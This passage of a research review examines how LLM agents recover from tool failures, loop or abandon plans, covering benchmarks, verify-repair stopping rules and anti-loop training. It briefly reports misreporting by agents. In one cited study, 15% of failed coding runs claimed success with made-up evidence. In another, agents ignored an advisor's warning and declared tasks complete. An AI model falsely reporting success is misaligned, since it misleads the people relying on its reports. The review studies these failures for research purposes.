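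Zhu and colleagues used three measures. The success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes. Among runs in which the agent meets a failure, the recovery rate is the share in which it responds correctly by retrying, finding another route or stopping when no route exists. Recovery cost measures wasted tool calls after a failure. If an agent takes eight calls when four would have been enough, its recovery cost is 0.5.

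A failed run has a recovery cost of 1, whether the agent gave up after one call or repeated the same call 20 times. Zhu and colleagues conclude that complex tasks trap agents in futile loops of trial and error, but a high recovery cost can't establish this. Counting repeated calls would give more direct evidence.

All nine models ran the failure tasks with two sets of instructions. The second set included hints that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that different combinations of tools might do the same job. Under these instructions, the agent had to check that results were complete and plausible, and to stop and explain why if no available approach could complete a required step.

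| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With hint | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Hidden, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Hidden, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With working tools, Claude completed 77.0% of tasks and Gemini 71.3%. The hint improved every model's overall score, which combines the three measures, but recovery from hidden failures remained poor. With the hint, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of visible, temporary failures but only about 28% of hidden, temporary ones. Calling the tool again would have worked in both cases, so the gap comes from models not noticing the hidden failures.

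Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher when tools worked, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. This comparison is only suggestive because the six models come from several developers and differ in more than size.

### Whether these agents replan too little

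On tasks with only one route, Claude's success after visible, temporary failures rose from 36% to 80% with the hint. This doesn't show that agents replan too little, because the right response to a temporary failure is to call the same tool again, which means keeping the plan. In one of these tasks, the agent that failed called a date converter once, received an error and never tried it again, even though the converter still worked.

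After a permanent failure, the agent should look for another route or, if none exists, stop. Stopping counts as success on tasks with only one route, and these tasks account for all of Gemini's improvement after visible, permanent failures. The hint raised its success on them from 9% to 60% by helping it recognize when to give up. On the other tasks, where it had to switch tools, its average success stayed at 37%, so the hint did not make it better at replanning.

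Claude's results are better evidence of too little replanning. On tasks with another route, the hint raised its success rate after visible, permanent failures from an average of 34% to about 46%. The alternatives were also available without the hint, so Claude had missed some that it could use. Some of the logs Zhu and colleagues include also show agents sticking with a failed approach. One agent stayed with a broken weather tool although another tool would have completed the task.

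The main problem with hidden failures is detecting them. Even if the agent had replanned after every step, it might still have accepted a stock count of −5 and based each new plan on it. The hint's advice to check the data could raise success without changing how often the agent planned. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some agents only the advice to check results and others only the advice to look for other routes.

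ToolMaze also provides little evidence about excessive replanning, because Zhu and colleagues gave the hint only for tasks in which a tool failed, where suspicion is useful. An agent with the same instructions and working tools might distrust good data or abandon a sound route. To measure that harm, the experiment would need to include tasks in which the tools work.

### When the checker makes mistakes

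An agent can also revise its work because another program flags it as wrong. In a verify-repair loop, a checker assesses a plan or answer, a language model revises it, and the checker assesses the new version. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied what happens when both the checker and the model make mistakes. The checker may reject a valid plan, the model's repair may break it, and the checker may then accept the broken version.

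They describe repair by two probabilities. An invalid plan becomes valid with probability α, and a valid plan becomes invalid with probability β. If the agent thinks its current plan is valid with probability *b*, one more repair changes the chance of having a valid plan by

(1 − *b*)·α − *b*·β.

The first term is the expected gain from fixing an invalid plan and the second is the expected loss from breaking a valid one. The agent should stop when the loss is at least as large as the gain, which happens when

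*b* ≥ α/(α + β).

To estimate *b*, the probability that the plan is valid, the agent runs the checker on the same plan eight times and allows for the checker's error rates. Suppose 70% of first plans for the web shop are valid, and the checker accepts 80% of valid plans and 30% of invalid ones. If it accepts the current plan five times out of eight, *b* rises to 88%. With a repairer that fixes 40% of invalid plans and breaks 20% of valid ones, the threshold for stopping is 67%, so the agent should stop. With a better repairer that fixes 60% and breaks only 5%, the threshold is 92%, so the agent should repair the plan again. A fixed number of acceptances is therefore a poor rule for stopping, because the right choice also depends on the repairer.

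The rule looks only one repair ahead and assumes the error rates stay the same. It also treats the eight votes as independent, although a checker that misjudges a plan once may make the same mistake in every vote.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule mainly on mathematics, but also on programming and tool use. The table gives the share of valid final answers to a set of school mathematics problems. The last column shows a fallback method that keeps the current answer unless a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. Repair was usually harmful in the stress settings, partly because the experiment deliberately used mismatched prompts.

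| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | Stopping rule | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 7B, stress | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, stress | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

For Qwen 3B under stress, the stopping rule ended with 60.6 percentage points more valid answers than always making five repairs, and it made only 0.72 repairs on average. But the five-repair agent kept repairing even when the checker approved its answer. A simpler rule, stopping once most votes were favourable, gave 69.0% valid answers, only 3.2 points fewer than the more complicated rule. The more complicated rule beat making no repairs by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

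In the favourable setting, constant repair did better than the stopping rule, which stopped too early on some answers. Five rounds of repair raised the share of valid answers by 13.5 percentage points. An agent that always kept its first answer would have done worst. A good rule therefore depends on measuring how often repairs help and how often they do damage. Wu and colleagues estimated these rates from up to 300 labelled examples of answers before and after repair, which a designer may not have for a new task.

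The stopping rule failed badly with the Llama checker, which accepted valid and invalid answers at almost the same rate. This made its error rates very hard to estimate. The calibration estimate was that the checker rejected 7.7% of valid answers, but it actually rejected 60.9%. A rejection therefore looked like strong evidence of a mistake, and the agent kept repairing answers that had been right.

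The fallback method avoided that collapse because it uses a switching margin, replacing an answer only when a rival has enough extra votes. With a margin of five votes out of eight, an answer with four votes can't be replaced, since a rival would need nine. With the Llama checker, the margin raised the final share of valid answers by 45 percentage points compared with keeping the answer with the most votes. In the other settings, its effect ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. These experiments directly support using a switching margin, but they tested only small models revising short answers, and the margin helped greatly only when the checker's votes were nearly uninformative.

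Repair was cautious in the travel experiment because the software replaced only the lost bookings. Wu and colleagues instead let a language model rewrite the whole answer at each repair, which often did damage. In one test, the share of valid answers rose from 45% to 87% after two repairs, then fell to 12% by the sixth after the prompts became mismatched. When the model wrote a new answer from scratch each time, the share stayed between 47% and 85%. A model asked to repair its plan may not keep the good parts, so a scaffold that relies on repair for stability has to compare the old and new versions or restrict which steps the model can change.

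## Counts of loops and dropped plans in recorded runs

Researchers can also collect logs of runs that agents have already completed, label what went wrong in each one and count the labels. They don't have to change the agent's schedule or break a tool, so a study can cover thousands of runs. But someone first has to decide which repeated actions were loops and which were sensible retries.

### Rules, people and model judges

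Exact-match rules, like the one Otani and colleagues used to count identical calls, take little compute and always give the same result for the same log, but they don't account for what happened between the calls. Suppose the web-shop agent runs the discount test, edits the discount function and runs the test again. A rule that compares all the calls in the log would count the second test as a repeat, although the agent needs it to check whether the edit worked.

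Rules based on a lack of progress can make a similar mistake. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that warned an agent when its recent steps seemed to achieve nothing. In one shopping task, the warning got the agent out of a search loop. In another, the agent had been selecting product options, which left the page unchanged, and the same warning made it leave the page and lose its selections.

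Human annotators can take the agent's reasons into account. Bi and colleagues define a step loop as repeating earlier steps "without justification", so a retry after a temporary error wouldn't count. But people can disagree about what justifies a retry. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts marked the labels they were unsure of, then discussed those cases until they agreed. Annotators who know that a run failed may also be more likely to count a harmless retry as part of the failure.

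Researchers often report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Labelling by hand is slow, so large studies usually have a language model, called a model judge, label the logs using the definitions. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites a judge that matched expert labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. If both figures describe the same labels, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. Chance agreement is probably this high because most types of failure are absent from most logs, so a judge that always answered "absent" would often be right.

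Model judges do much worse on harder questions. When Bi and colleagues tested language models on attributing failures to their causes, the best one was right only 18.15% of the time without extra help. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judges disagreed about why runs had failed, even with the same inputs and definitions. A judge can do better on a narrower question, such as whether an agent needs help now. People agreed with the monitor built by Ji and colleagues in 86% of such cases.

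### Repeated steps in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail. The researchers developed the list from 150 logs, and their annotators agreed closely on how to apply it (kappa of 0.88). The researchers then used a model judge with 94% accuracy to help label more than 1,600 logs from seven software frameworks.

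Four of the labels concern repeated steps or lost tasks. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists their shares:

| Label | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% |
| Task derailment | 7.4% |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% |

The shares of all 14 labels add up to 100%, so each is a percentage of recorded failures, not of runs. A share of 15.7% therefore doesn't mean that about one run in six contained a loop.

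Step repetition is the most common label, but it covers both thrashing and perseveration. In a team, an agent may also repeat a step because another agent told it to. The three labels for derailed or lost tasks add up to 12.4% and cover both planning problems and lost records.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to agents that carry out investigations. Step repetition was the most common failure for every model, with 86 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But with Gemini, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. The researchers suggest that some repetition is a natural part of exploring. The label is meant only for repetition without progress, so the judge may have included useful retries, or the agents may have wasted steps and succeeded anyway.

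### Planning errors in longer tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied how failures change as tasks get longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens short tasks by adding steps or combining several into one. Agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude models produced more than 3,100 runs involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A model judge sorted the failures into seven types.

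The researchers conclude that planning errors and memory failures become dominant in longer tasks. They put 72.5% of failures in a broad group that includes planning errors, misunderstood instructions, problems in the environment and early mistakes that carry over into later steps, so the share due to planning alone must be smaller.

A planning error in HORIZON is also different from excessive replanning. It covers badly chosen or badly ordered steps, such as deleting a database backup before the data transfer has finished, and even individual commands with the wrong syntax. HORIZON has no separate count of loops because they are spread across several error types. A web agent that keeps clicking a broken button counts as accumulating past errors, while two agents that send each other messages forever count as making a planning error.

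Excessive replanning can't explain the planning failures in the robot tasks, because the model wrote a complete plan and the simulator carried it out without any revision. As the tasks got longer, success with GPT-5 models fell from 93% to 41%, then 26% and finally 7%.

HORIZON distinguishes two ways an agent can lose track of a task. In a memory limitation, an instruction has dropped out of the model's context. In catastrophic forgetting, as the paper uses the term, the instruction is usually still in context but the model ignores it. Re-deriving the subgoals might help with catastrophic forgetting by drawing the model's attention back to the instruction. With a memory limitation, the scaffold would first have to restore the instruction.

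The labels should be treated with caution. Two experts labelled 40 failed runs and agreed with a kappa of only 0.61. The model judge reached a kappa of 0.84, but it was compared with just one annotator. It may have learned to apply the categories as that person did, while another expert would have labelled many of the runs differently. Forty runs is also a small sample for seven types of failure in four kinds of task.

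### What coding agents do after a decisive error

The order of events can help separate a cause of failure from a symptom. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined agents that write code and manage files through the command line. They combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three scaffolds. Of the 1,794 runs they kept, 1,184 failed.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and decided on the final labels. Their kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across labels. Because both started from the model's draft, they may have agreed more often than they would have on unlabelled logs.

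In each failed run, the annotators marked the mistake that led to the failure (the decisive error) and the point after which the agent never got back on course. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and had reached the second point by about step 12. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents often continued for many more steps. The table shows what they mainly did in those steps.

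| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The 15% that repeated one approach show perseveration. The 24% that repaired the wrong problem are harder to classify because the agent tried different repairs but kept the same mistaken diagnosis. It may have replanned many times without going back to reconsider it. Re-deriving the subgoals could have helped if that had made the agent question the diagnosis.

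The counts don't show whether this repetition caused the failures or resulted from them. Most of it came after the decisive error, which suggests that it was a symptom. But Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable only because they saw no later recovery, and they don't claim that recovery was impossible. An agent might still have recovered if it had stopped repeating itself.

The most common decisive error, at 30.7% of failed runs, was a false premise, in which the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. Missing knowledge followed at 24.0%, then neglected requirements at 14.9%. The study had no category for replanning too often, so it can't show how common that is.

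In one run, a false premise led an agent to drop a valid plan. Gemini had to create a shared folder in a particular place. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, but `sudo` was not installed. The agent then put two commands on one line, the first to create the folder without `sudo` and the second to add a group of users with `sudo`. The same error came back, and the agent wrongly concluded that it wasn't allowed to create the folder. It eventually created the folder somewhere else, and the run failed.

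But the agent had joined the commands so that the second would run only if the first succeeded, so the error meant that the folder had been created. The agent abandoned a working plan because it misread the error, and a longer replanning interval would at best have delayed the mistake.

Other results also suggest that agents often respond too little to signs of error. Successful and failed runs showed visible signs about equally often (74% and 72%). Before the point of no return, agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Timing may explain part of this gap, because the first visible sign in a failed run typically appeared around step 16, a few steps after the run was lost.

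*Ask Your Advisor* found a clearer example in agents that consult a stronger model. In some failed runs, the stronger model's last message was a warning that the agent was off track. In each of these runs, the agent received the warning but corrected nothing and declared the task complete.

### Repeated actions on the web

Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, compared a step-by-step agent with one that wrote a full plan before starting. Both used GPT-4o-mini and attempted 812 tasks on test websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map. The planning agent kept its plan in the prompt but chose each action after seeing the current page, and could depart from the plan.

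Shahnovsky and Dror measure repetition with the Repetitiveness Rate, which is 1 minus the average share of repeated actions, so a higher rate means less repetition. In their discussion, however, they treat a high rate as more repetition, which contradicts their own formula. The step-by-step agent scored 0.79 and the planning agent 0.81, which means that about 21% of the step-by-step agent's actions were repeats, compared with 19% for the planning agent.

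This small advantage disappears if we estimate the number of repeats instead of the share. The step-by-step agent averaged 15 steps per task, which gives about 3.2 repeats, and the planning agent averaged 20, which gives about 3.8. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying two averages, but they suggest that the full plan did not reduce wasted actions.

A model judge counted an action as a repeat only if it had the same meaning as the one immediately before it. The measure therefore misses agents that alternate between two actions, as does the rule that Seah and colleagues used. But it would count two repeats for an agent that scrolled down a long page three times.

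Some repeats had little to do with planning. Sometimes the agent chose a sensible action but the software failed to carry it out, so the agent tried again. In one case, it wrote "direction=down" inside a scroll command that accepted only "down". The planning agent's instructions used the word "direction" when describing the command, which may have encouraged the mistake. Clarifying the instructions would be a better remedy than changing how often the agent replans.

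It is also unclear how much the repeats affected success. Shahnovsky and Dror report overall success rates of 38.4% for the step-by-step agent and 36.3% for the planning agent, but neither agent has a rate above 13% on any of the five websites. An average can't be higher than every number in it, so either the overall rates are wrong or the website figures measure something else.

### Overthinking and abandoned thoughts

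*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron et al., 2025) studied 4,018 runs of agents that fix bugs in software projects. A model judge scored each run for overthinking, defined as the agent relying on its own reasoning when it should have acted and looked at the result. Runs with higher scores tended to be less successful.

The score combines three behaviours: planning at length without acting, taking several actions at once without waiting for the results, and stopping because of a predicted outcome that the agent hasn't checked. An agent that gives up early therefore counts as overthinking even if it made one short plan and never revised it, so the score does not measure how often an agent replanned.

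Cuadron and colleagues also improved performance by almost 30% when they selected solutions with lower overthinking scores. The score is therefore useful for spotting bad attempts, but the result doesn't show that overthinking made them bad, because selecting a better attempt doesn't change how the agent behaves.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to abandoned plans in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. On difficult problems, including mathematics, the models often dropped a promising approach and started another before they had explored it properly, and frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. Accuracy rose when the researchers made the models less likely to write words that introduce a switch. Because the researchers changed the behaviour itself, this is better evidence than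 a count that switching causes errors.

However, the study concerns reasoning within one answer, not plans carried out in the world. A model that drops a line of thought loses only some text and can return to the idea a paragraph later, while the web-shop agent may leave broken files behind if it drops a repair halfway through. But the agent can run a test to check whether its current approach works, and a model reasoning on its own gets no such feedback.

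### Hard tasks cause both

If agents that replan more also fail more, task difficulty could explain both, even if replanning does no harm. Hard tasks produce more failed steps and unexpected results, which give an agent more reasons to replan. The agent is also more likely to fail at a hard task, however often it replans.

The total can be misleading. Suppose agents attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and we group the runs by how often the agent replanned.

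| Tasks | Replanned often | Replanned seldom |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 succeeded (90%) | 64 of 80 succeeded (80%) |
| Hard | 24 of 80 succeeded (30%) | 4 of 20 succeeded (20%) |
| All | 42 of 100 succeeded (42%) | 68 of 100 succeeded (68%) |

Among tasks of the same difficulty, agents that replanned often had a success rate 10 percentage points higher than agents that didn't. Across all tasks, their success rate was 26 points lower, because most of the frequent replanning happened on hard tasks.

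In 9,374 runs of coding agents, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that longer runs were more likely to fail, but once they controlled for task difficulty, longer runs were more likely to succeed. A raw link between long runs and failure therefore can't be used as evidence that agents replan too much, especially since run length isn't the same as replanning. The result doesn't prove that extra steps help either, since a successful agent may take longer simply because it gets far enough to test its work.

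Failure can also inflate loop counts, as it may have inflated the backtracking counts in POGS, because a stuck agent may continue until it reaches a step limit. Counting loops per step would only partly correct for this, since an agent may repeat itself more once it has run out of useful things to try.

A better analysis would compare several runs of the same task. The logs collected by Zhao and colleagues could support this, because all 21 combinations of model and scaffold attempted the same 89 tasks. For each task, a researcher could check whether the agents that changed plans most were the ones that failed. The result could still reflect differences between the models, since a weak model may change plans more often and solve fewer tasks. To rule that out, the researcher would have to keep the model the same and vary how often it replans, as Paglieri and colleagues did.

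## Experiments on what causes and stops loops

In several experiments on loops, the agent chooses its next step after every action, and the researchers change something else, such as the text that records a failed call or the model that makes the choice. If loops become much rarer while the agent still chooses as often, frequent replanning alone can't have caused them.

### Rewriting the record of a failed call

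When a call fails, most scaffolds add the call and its error message to the context so that the model will try something else. *Feedback That Backfires* tested this approach on six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, using simulated office tools such as a calendar and a contact list. Each test step had four candidate calls, only one of them correct. The models gave one particular wrong call an average probability of 6% before any attempt and 54% after the context showed that call failing.

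The main cause is copying. Language models tend to repeat text that is already in their context, and the failed call is now part of it. To separate copying from the effect of the error message, the experiment also replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." This splits the change into two parts:

change in log-probability = effect of seeing the call + effect of the error message

For the largest model, the figures were 13.9 = 11.7 + 2.2, where each increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Overall, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message also made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and its argument again. When the models repaired Python programs instead, Python's own error messages made them slightly less likely to rewrite the same program, but copying far outweighed this.

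A longer error message with a hint about the correct argument made no measurable difference, while quoting the failed call a second time made the agent more likely to repeat it. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

The 31% figure for exact repeats comes from a separate test that compared six ways of handling a failed call. In that test, one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose its own actions in 24 tasks of up to six steps.

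| After a failed call, the scaffold | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error (standard) | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the call but blocks its exact text | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Uses a description and blocks the text | 7% | 4% | 33% |
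| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt caused the most repetition because it restored the context that had produced the failure. The model always chose the most likely next token, so the same context led to the same call. A model that chooses tokens with some randomness would probably repeat itself less.

This result seems to conflict with the first test, where the record of a failure encouraged repetition. But the researchers wrote the wrong calls in that test, and the models would seldom have chosen them unprompted. In the second test, each failed call was the model's own first choice. The standard record therefore encourages copying but still does better than no record.

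Blocking a call stops the repetition but doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one task, the agent made the same faulty call to save a file five times in a row. With the block in place, it added pieces of the error message to the faulty call as an extra argument, so it never repeated a call exactly, but it still failed. Fewer repeats also didn't lead to more solved tasks. The agent solved four more tasks with the instruction not to repeat calls than with the standard record, but the instruction's effect on repetition could be due to chance.

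The agent could change course at every step but kept making the same call, which is perseveration. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and the study tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters. The percentages may therefore be a poor guide to the much larger models that most people use as agents.

### Giving the agent false results

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) made loops rarer by giving an agent false information. The agent, GPT-4o, had to discover how to free one of four movable parts in a simulated mechanical puzzle, where some parts blocked others. After each action, the simulator reported the wrong outcome with a set probability.

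With accurate reports, the agent solved 23.3% of its trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved roughly two-thirds, about 2.85 times as many. Each figure comes from 30 trials. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop when the same series of three or more actions appeared at least twice in a trial. Loops were about 26% less common when 40% of the reports were false. At higher rates of false reports, success fell again and loops became more common.

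An agent that loops more when its information is perfect is failing to use that information, which again looks like perseveration. The false reports may have led the agent to try moves it would otherwise have missed. However, the link between loops and success is only a correlation. As with backtracking in POGS, failed trials last longer, so the agent has more chances to repeat itself.

### Removing the record of past actions

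Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop as a call that the agent has made before, with identical arguments and an identical result. In symbols, step *t* is a loop if

(callₜ, resultₜ) = (callᵢ, resultᵢ) for some earlier step *i*.

The rule ignores spacing and argument order. Rerunning a test after an edit counts as a loop only if the result is unchanged. A run counts as looping if it has even one repeat, although looping runs in one comparison averaged 6.5 repeats.

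The main experiments used CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got the position (3, 0). It then ran the same search twice more without marking that server as visited, so the search could only return the same position.

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history in context, and in 57.3% when the scaffold replaced older steps with a summary to save space. At 300 points after a summary, Chen and colleagues had the model choose its next action both with and without the record of its latest completed call. It repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Many of these loops therefore occur because the model redoes work whose record was lost.

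However, agents still looped in 52.0% of runs when the summaries listed every call, and in 62.7% when the summaries had a ledger of attempted actions. In a quarter of the runs with ordinary summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model often fails to use a record it has.

Small risks also add up over a run. If an agent has a 3.3% chance of repeating a call at each of 11 steps, the chance of at least one repeat is 1 − 0.967¹¹, or about 31%. That is close to the loop rate with full history, where runs averaged 12 steps. The comparison is rough because the 3.3% covers only repeats of the latest call, but it shows that an agent can usually avoid repeating calls in its history and still loop in almost a third of its runs.

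### Training an agent on its own recoveries

Chen and colleagues then trained the model instead of changing its context. Their method teaches the model to avoid each looping action and prefer the first later action in the same run that differs from it and isn't a loop. In the server task, the model learns to prefer marking the server over searching again, given the history just before the repeated search. If the agent never recovers from a loop, the method discards that example. It doesn't need information about whether the run succeeded, so failed runs can also supply training data.

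After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of CodeGym runs, down from 57.3%. Reinforcement learning with a direct penalty for each looping action reduced the rate only to 15.0%. Training the model to imitate the recoveries without the contrasting loops left the rate at 37.7%, so the model also needed examples of what to avoid.

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
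|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 26.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

Task success rose by only 0.8 percentage points for Qwen3-8B but by 5.6 to 7.2 points for the other three models. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of looping runs and 68% of the others. If the loops had caused that entire 17-point gap, removing them from 51% of runs should have raised success by about 9 points, so for this model they were mostly a symptom of failure rather than a cause.

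For Qwen3-14B, however, the same calculation almost exactly matches the actual gain. The gap was 23 points and the loop rate fell by 31 points, which predicts a gain of about 7 points. The larger model may have been able to use the steps it saved. But the match may be a coincidence, because the training could have improved the model's choices in other ways and the failure rates came from a different set of tasks.

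Some of the reduction in loops came from agents stopping earlier. The average Qwen3-8B run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five. Chen and colleagues also froze the history at 250 points where an agent had looped and checked what the model did next. Training cut repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the model chose the recorded recovery no more often than before. Instead, it submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. Because the points were fixed, shorter runs can't explain the fall in repeats there. However, an agent that answers too soon may give up on tasks it could have solved.

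Training reduced useless repeated calls more than useful ones. Among the repeats that remained, the share that returned new information rose from 29.9% to 69.8%. A program that blocks duplicate calls and returns their earlier results did not reduce how often the untrained model proposed them. The model proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 69.8% without it.

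### Handing a stuck agent to another model

A scaffold can also call on a second model when an agent repeats itself. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a fast model that scores a list of permitted actions without writing reasoning. When Jev proposes an action that has already run twice in the same observed state, the scaffold intercepts the proposal, and a slower language model chooses up to two actions before Jev resumes.

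In one household task, Jev had to put a cool tomato in a microwave but put it in without cooling it first. Jev then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. After the interception, the language model opened the microwave and took out the tomato, and Jev went on to finish the task. Without the language model's help, Jev ran out of steps.

Yu and colleagues tested this method with seven language models on household tasks (ALFWorld), map navigation (MapReader) and a cooking game. The last two rows of the table are averages over those seven models.

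| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, taking its next-best action instead of a repeat | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, with a language model's help after repeats | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| A language model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

The second row shows that stopping repetition solves only part of the problem. On MapReader, taking the next-best action cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42, but the agent still failed 38% of the tasks. With help from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the language models, it made more excess repeats (282) but failed only 3% of the tasks, so choosing a better next action mattered more than choosing a different one.

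The timing of the help may also matter. When the language model stepped in at random for about the same number of actions, success was 74% on MapReader and 75% in the cooking game, compared with 99% and 86% when repeats triggered the help. But random help lasted one action at a time and triggered help could last two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

Runs with repeated actions usually failed, but not always. When Jev worked alone, it took the same action in the same state at least three times in 159 of the 334 runs, and 24 of those runs succeeded (14 of 44 on ALFWorld, 3 of 64 on MapReader and 7 of 51 in cooking). Without such repetition, 173 of 175 runs succeeded. A scaffold that ended every run with this kind of repetition would therefore have stopped 24 runs that went on to succeed. Giving the agent brief help is less risky because the agent can continue the task.

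The trigger can also come too late. In the cooking game, GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it chose every action, but only 83 when it helped Jev. All 17 losses followed an irreversible mistake by Jev, such as ruining an ingredient. A rule triggered by repetition can't prevent such mistakes.

It is hard to say whether Jev was replanning too much or too little. It kept repeating actions that had achieved nothing, which is perseveration. But it also chose each action separately and sometimes undid the previous one, as when it closed the microwave without taking out the tomato. Committing to two actions at a time might have prevented that loop. Yu and colleagues varied how long the language model kept control but not how many actions Jev chose at a time, so they did not test this.

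### Removing the plan from the context

An agent can also lose track of what it is doing because the scaffold deletes its plan. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan near the start of household tasks in ALFWorld and compared four ways of managing the model's context, with 150 runs for each.

| What the agent can see | Success |
|---|---|
| Its full history | 56.7% |
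| Its instructions and the four latest messages | 22.0% |
| The same, with the plan always kept | 20.7% |
| The same, with reminders of the plan when a probe signals its loss | 24.7% |

The probe was a small statistical model that read the language model's internal activity and estimated how much the plan still affected it. It triggered about six reminders per run. Neither the reminders nor the permanently visible plan came close to restoring the lost 34.7 percentage points.

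The first version of *Plans Don't Persist* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) attributed the fall in performance to removing the plan. The revised version withdraws that claim because the scaffold had also deleted most of the agent's actions and observations. Chen and colleagues still cite the paper as evidence that removing plans sharply lowers performance, but the experiment can't show this.

The failed reminders are more informative. A plan to take a tomato, cool it and put it in the microwave doesn't much help an agent that can't tell whether it has already cooled the tomato. This would fit the 48.8% repeat rate that Chen and colleagues found after they deleted the record of a call. However, Mehta and Datta did not count loops, and they could not calculate margins of error because they no longer had the results of individual runs.

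A further test compared no reminders, reminders triggered by the probe and reminders at every opportunity. On 30 tasks, the number solved differed by at most one across the three agents. The paper calls the last condition "always-replan", but the scaffold only showed the old plan again, so the test doesn't show how often an agent should make a new one. The only lesson about dropped plans concerns memory, since an agent that seems to abandon a valid plan may have lost the record it needs to follow it.

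### Loops that fewer replans could prevent or worsen

Planning less often is most likely to help an agent that keeps restarting a sound sequence of steps. The agent in the server task had to find a server and then mark it. If it had planned both steps together and carried them out before choosing again, it would have marked the server before its next search. This fits Otani and colleagues' finding that Gemini made far fewer repeated calls when it wrote a full plan. Chen and colleagues did not vary how often the agent planned in CodeGym, so the benefit there is still a prediction.

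Replanning less often could also reduce repeated work after the scaffold deletes part of the history, since the agent may start over each time it makes a new plan from an incomplete record. But the old plan has to stay in the context with a note of which steps are complete. Mehta and Datta's agent with a permanently visible plan had no such note for its older steps.

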